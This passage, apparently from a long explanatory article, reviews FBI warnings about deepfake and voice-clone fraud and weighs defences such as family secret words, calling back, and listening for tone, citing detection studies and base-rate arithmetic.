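The announcement also lists videos that "prove" an online contact is a "real person". A recording sent in private shows only what the sender chose to make. A live call is a stronger test because the victim can ask for something unexpected, though face-changing software makes it less reliable. Even if the face is genuine, the victim still does not know who controls the trading site.

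The last use of fake video on the FBI's list, promotional clips for investment scams, is the easiest to verify because criminals publish the clips. Swartz and colleagues describe videos on Facebook in 2023 in which Elon Musk seemed to recommend a trading platform called Quantum AI. The makers dubbed a cloned voice over real footage of Musk at conferences and on podcasts. The videos received tens of thousands of views, and people who invested could not withdraw their money.

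### How the FBI extended the list

In May 2025 the FBI warned of texts and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The sender established rapport, then suggested moving to another messaging platform and sent a malicious link that could give access to the recipient's accounts. The sender could then target the contacts in those accounts. The FBI described the audio as voice memos, so these too were recordings, not live calls.

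The FBI had previously dated the campaign to April 2025, but in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, published in December 2025, it traced the activity back to 2023. According to the notice, the impostors might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or say that a company was considering the recipient for its board. They might then ask for a passport copy, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to an associate or a code that would let them copy the recipient's contact list. Only some of this is financial fraud, and CyberScoop reported that the impostors also sought sensitive or classified information.

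Another FBI alert that December, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025), described criminals who text a ransom demand and follow it with a photo or video of the supposed captive, altered from material found online. A close look may reveal a missing tattoo or scar, or a body with the wrong proportions, so some criminals set the image to disappear after a short time. The FBI also warned families who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them.

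The alert never mentions AI, and a criminal could alter a photograph with ordinary editing software. But the security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the alert as a warning about "AI-assisted" kidnapping scams (Schneier, 2025, *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams*). He guessed that the scam rarely works and that criminals will therefore try to automate it.

In July 2026 the FBI described deepfake videos that send fraud victims to copies of the IC3 website. In one, a senior FBI leader appears to encourage people to file a complaint. Only the complaint form works on the fake site, and every other link leads back to the home page. The form collects the victim's name, telephone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, then displays a reference number and a message saying that someone will be in touch. This gives the criminals a list of people who have already fallen for a scam and the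 amount each one lost.

Scammers can impersonate IC3 without video. In an April 2025 alert, the FBI (2025) said it had received more than 100 reports of IC3 impersonation between December 2023 and February 2025, typically from people who had been offered help recovering lost money. The July alert also describes an impostor who posed as an agent and wrote to a victim on Facebook Messenger.

The FBI's October 2026 alert concerned the midterm elections. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, quotes the bureau's warning that criminals use AI to produce convincing voices, images and messages in the names of candidates and campaigns. Some ask for donations or offer shares in a "campaign investment pool" that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins. Others send voters to fake registration pages to collect personal details. The FBI had already described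 the investment pool fraud in *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024). Candidates are easier to impersonate than a victim's grandchild because hours of their speech are public and few donors know them well enough to notice a mistake.

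## Do the secret word and the other suggested defences work?

The FBI's secret word relies on private knowledge shared by the listener and the person being impersonated. A grandmother can use such knowledge to test a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice, but a donor shares none with a candidate whose voice has been cloned.

A criminal who has only a recording of a relative's voice cannot supply a secret word the family agreed on in private, however good the voice clone is. The word works just as well against a human mimic or a fake video call, so the person asking for it doesn't have to decide whether AI is involved.

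The technology site Ars Technica traced the idea of using a secret word as a defence against AI to a March 2023 post by the developer Asara Near. Families used such words long before that. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor recalls having one in elementary school in case a stranger came to the car line and claimed the parents had sent them.

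### How a secret word fails

The most common failure is probably that nobody asks for the word. Jennifer DeStefano, who received the fake kidnapping call in Arizona, wrote in her testimony that people "more than likely, never" stop a relative in despair to check who they are. In a survey of more than 3,000 adults for the British bank Starling, reported by CNN (2024), 8% said they would send a friend or relative as much money as they asked for, even if the call seemed strange. A family can reduce this risk by asking for the word whenever a caller urgently wants money, however convincing the voice.

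People also forget a word they almost never use. Hany Farid told Scientific American that family members should quiz each other on it occasionally. A real relative may forget the word, especially after a car crash, so a wrong answer does not prove fraud but is a reason to check some other way.

The secret word is also harder to use when a distress call has a second speaker. A supposed lawyer has no reason to know the word and can say that the grandchild is in a cell and can't come to the phone. A supposed kidnapper can refuse to put the child on. The family has to treat that refusal as a failed test, which is hard for a mother to do while a man is threatening her daughter.

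Some secret words are easy to guess. The security site WeLiveSecurity advises against pets and favourite sports teams, which a criminal could find on social media. Relatives can also leak a good word. When another Scientific American editor proposed a question that only the family could answer, a relative immediately typed the answer into a group chat. A caller may also coax the word out of a frightened person who offers hints. *Question EVERYTHING*, a British advice page from the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner, warns people never to prompt a caller with personal information. A criminal could also ring the grandson first, pose as the grandmother and ask him to remind her of the word. Families should therefore agree on the word in person, and replace it if anyone has said it to a suspicious caller.

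One pair of siblings at the magazine avoid most of these problems with an authenticator app, which generates login codes. They linked their phones so that both show the same changing six-digit code. One asks for the code, the other gives the first three digits, and the one who asked replies with the last three. This proves to each who the other is, and an eavesdropper can't reuse the code later. An impostor guessing three digits has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But both siblings need to have their phones with them, and many grandparents would find the procedure a nuisance.

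The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends a simpler backup, which is to ask a question that only the real person could answer. The Ferrari executive asked a similar question. This method requires no preparation, though the answer may be online.

Few families seem to have a secret word. Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026), a survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness but only 18% had created a family code word. Malwarebytes sells scam protection, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about scams. There appears to be no survey of how many people can still recall their word, and no trial of whether having one stops them from paying a scammer.

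The nearest experiment is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a simulated scam. One person in each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The participants found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive and saw code words as the only immediate defence. This is the opinion of 14 people, and the experiment does not show how many would remember to ask for the code word. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, one of whom described a family that began using code words after fake emergency calls with AI voices.

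### Calling back

A family without a secret word can still hang up and ring the relative. The FBI advised people to hang up, look up the number independently and dial it, but only when a caller claims to represent a bank or another organisation. The advice works equally well for calls that seem to come from relatives. NCOA's *What Are AI Scams*, a guide for older Americans, passes on the same suggestion from the head of research at the security company McAfee. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach their bank, according to Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*.

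Criminals can make a call appear to come from a relative's number, but this changes only what the victim's phone displays. Calling back is therefore safe if the number matches the one already saved for that relative, because the new call should reach the relative's real phone. An unfamiliar number may belong to the criminal.

Calling back can also show that the story is false, for example if a grandson who is supposedly in a police cell answers from the library. If the victim is too frightened to hang up, someone else can make the call, as happened in DeStefano's case.

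The relative may not answer, and the scammer may claim that their phone is broken or has been confiscated. The family can then try a friend, a spouse or the police station where the relative is supposedly being held. A secret word is most useful when all of these fail. For most families, calling back is the better first step because nobody needs to have prepared or remembered anything.

### Listening closely

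The FBI also advises people to listen to a caller's "tone and word choice" to tell a loved one from a cloned voice. Experiments give little support to the advice about tone.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. They typically gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. The other listeners heard single clips and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as AI-generated and 67.4% of the real voices as real.

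With that accuracy, a verdict of "fake" means little if clones are rare. Suppose that 1 urgent call in 100 uses a clone, a figure chosen only for illustration. In 10,000 urgent calls there would be 100 clones, and listeners would identify about 61 of them. But they would also mistake 32.6% of the 9,900 real callers for fakes, which is about 3,227 people. The chance that a call judged "fake" really is a clone would be:

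61 ÷ (61 + 3,227) ≈ 2%

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of urgent calls that use clones. If it were half, the verdict would be right about 65% of the time. A false alarm also does little harm if the listener calls back. Trusting a clone can cost the listener money, and listeners took 39% of the clones for real people.

A larger and newer test gives almost the same result. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. If 1 recording in 100 were a clone, a "fake" verdict would again be right about 2% of the time. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services. Accuracy on real recordings had been 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game. The researchers attribute the fall to growing distrust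 of recorded speech, but they also used newer sets of real recordings, some of which may have been harder to judge.

Practice helped a little. Players scored 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%, though some weaker players may have quit by then. The researchers' own software was right 94.5% of the time. If it were that accurate on both real and fake voices, and 1 call in 100 were a clone, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

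In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones could sound as real as human voices. They had removed breaths and other noises from both the clones and the human recordings, which took away some clues a listener might use. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used short scripts for bank, tax and lottery scams that included "um" and "uh". Their 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. But the study used only two AI voices and two human ones, so the quirks of a single voice could have affected the score substantially. The AI voices were also generic, so the study is weak evidence on whether people can recognise a relative's voice.

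People in these experiments knew they had to judge voices. The 2024 preprint of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* warned that people on real calls may pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) found no general loss of accuracy when 30 listeners did a simple memory task at the same time, but such a task doesn't reproduce the distress of hearing what sounds like one's child screaming.

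### Whether relatives hear the difference

In most of these tests, the listeners did not know the speakers. Lavan and colleagues point out that people may do better with voices they know well, which would make the FBI's advice more reasonable for families, but the evidence so far is mixed.

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to about 80% for familiar ones. In the paper's own test, 28 Spanish listeners scored 76.7% on celebrities whose voices they knew and 73.9% on the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment where participants recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. But people know a daughter's voice much better than a professor's or a celebrity's.

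*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closer to the family case. Its 47 main participants rated recordings and clones of themselves and a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Friends apparently hear something that strangers miss, but the ratings do not show whether they would identify a clone as fake, especially in an emergency.

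Familiarity with a child's voice might even work against a parent. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) explains that recognising a voice requires hearing the same person through large changes in how they sound. A mother who knows how her daughter sounds with a cold, or in tears, may also overlook differences between her daughter's voice and a clone of it.

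Word choice is probably a better clue than tone because, like the secret word, it can test what the caller knows. A caller posing as a grandson may use the wrong name for his grandmother, for example. The listening experiments did not measure this kind of clue. But a clip of someone crying "Mom, I messed up" offers few words to judge.

### Looking for flaws in pictures and video

The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands or feet, unrealistic teeth or eyes, inaccurate shadows, and lag. But it admits in the same announcement that AI-generated content can be difficult to identify, and IC3 has since said that synthetic content is getting harder to detect.

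Experiments support this, especially for still images. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. With video, viewers did slightly better than chance on clips of people talking, and were right 80% or more of the time on political speeches, where they may know how the politician normally talks. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found 55.5% accuracy across all types of media, and a 2025 study by Cooke and colleagues, which also found results near chance.

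A criminal can also generate several pictures and discard any with bad hands. According to Lavan and colleagues, some researchers who test AI-generated faces remove the obvious failures beforehand for this reason. A visible flaw is still a useful warning, but a picture without one may be a better fake or a stolen photograph of a real person. The tip doesn't help someone who cannot see the picture.

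It may also make people overconfident. In an AARP survey (2025), more than half of consumers were somewhat or very confident that they could detect a fraud attempt. Al Jundi's *Most People Unable to Distinguish Real from AI-Generated Speech, Study Finds* mentions a February 2026 study by two Australian universities in which most people overestimated their ability to spot synthetic faces. Older Americans seem less confident about AI in particular. In a University of Michigan poll cited by AARP, only 6% of people aged 50 and over were very confident that they could spot false information made with it.

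### Keeping one's voice and face offline

The FBI suggests that people limit what they post, make their accounts private and accept only followers they know. This probably comes too late to protect most people's voices. A short clip is enough to clone a voice, so someone would have to remove almost every public recording of theirs, including those posted by friends, schools and employers. In the Malwarebytes survey, 19% had turned off their voicemail recording, which removes one possible sample but may leave several others.

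Private accounts also hide the names, trips and family relationships that make a distress call believable, as well as pets' names, which a scammer might guess as the secret word. They may protect people from sextortion too, since the criminal needs a photograph to alter. But they do nothing against a romance scammer who uses an AI-generated face, and executives and politicians can hardly keep their voices private.

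### Which tip stops which fraud

The FBI listed its seven tips without saying which frauds each could prevent. The table matches them to the main frauds and extends the tip about calling back to include relatives and executives.

| Fraud | Most useful tip | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Distress call in a relative's voice | Call the relative back, or ask for the secret word | The relative can't be reached, or nobody asks |
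| Caller posing as a bank, the police or an executive | Hang up and call a number found independently | The victim obeys an order to keep the matter secret |
| Fake website asking for personal details | Never share sensitive information with people met only online or by phone | The site looks official, so the rule doesn't seem to apply |
| Romance scam | Never send money to someone met only online | After months of messages, the friend no longer feels like a stranger |
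| Fake trading site | The same rule | The payment looks like a deposit into the victim's own account |
| Sextortion with an altered photograph | Limit public photographs | One picture may be enough |
| Investment club promoting a real stock | None | The victim buys real shares, possibly through an ordinary broker |

A secret word cannot help with a stranger met online, because there is no earlier relationship to verify. The scammer could even agree on a word with the victim and give it correctly every time. The rule against sending money to such strangers suits these frauds much better, because it doesn't require the victim to judge whether a face or voice is real, and it still applies after a live video call.

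This rule also applies to far more of the losses than the secret word does, because investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses in IC3's count. To be useful against those scams, it has to cover deposits on any trading site recommended by someone the victim has never met, even if the account is in the victim's name and a small withdrawal has already worked. It still doesn't cover the investment clubs, whose members may send no money to the organisers.
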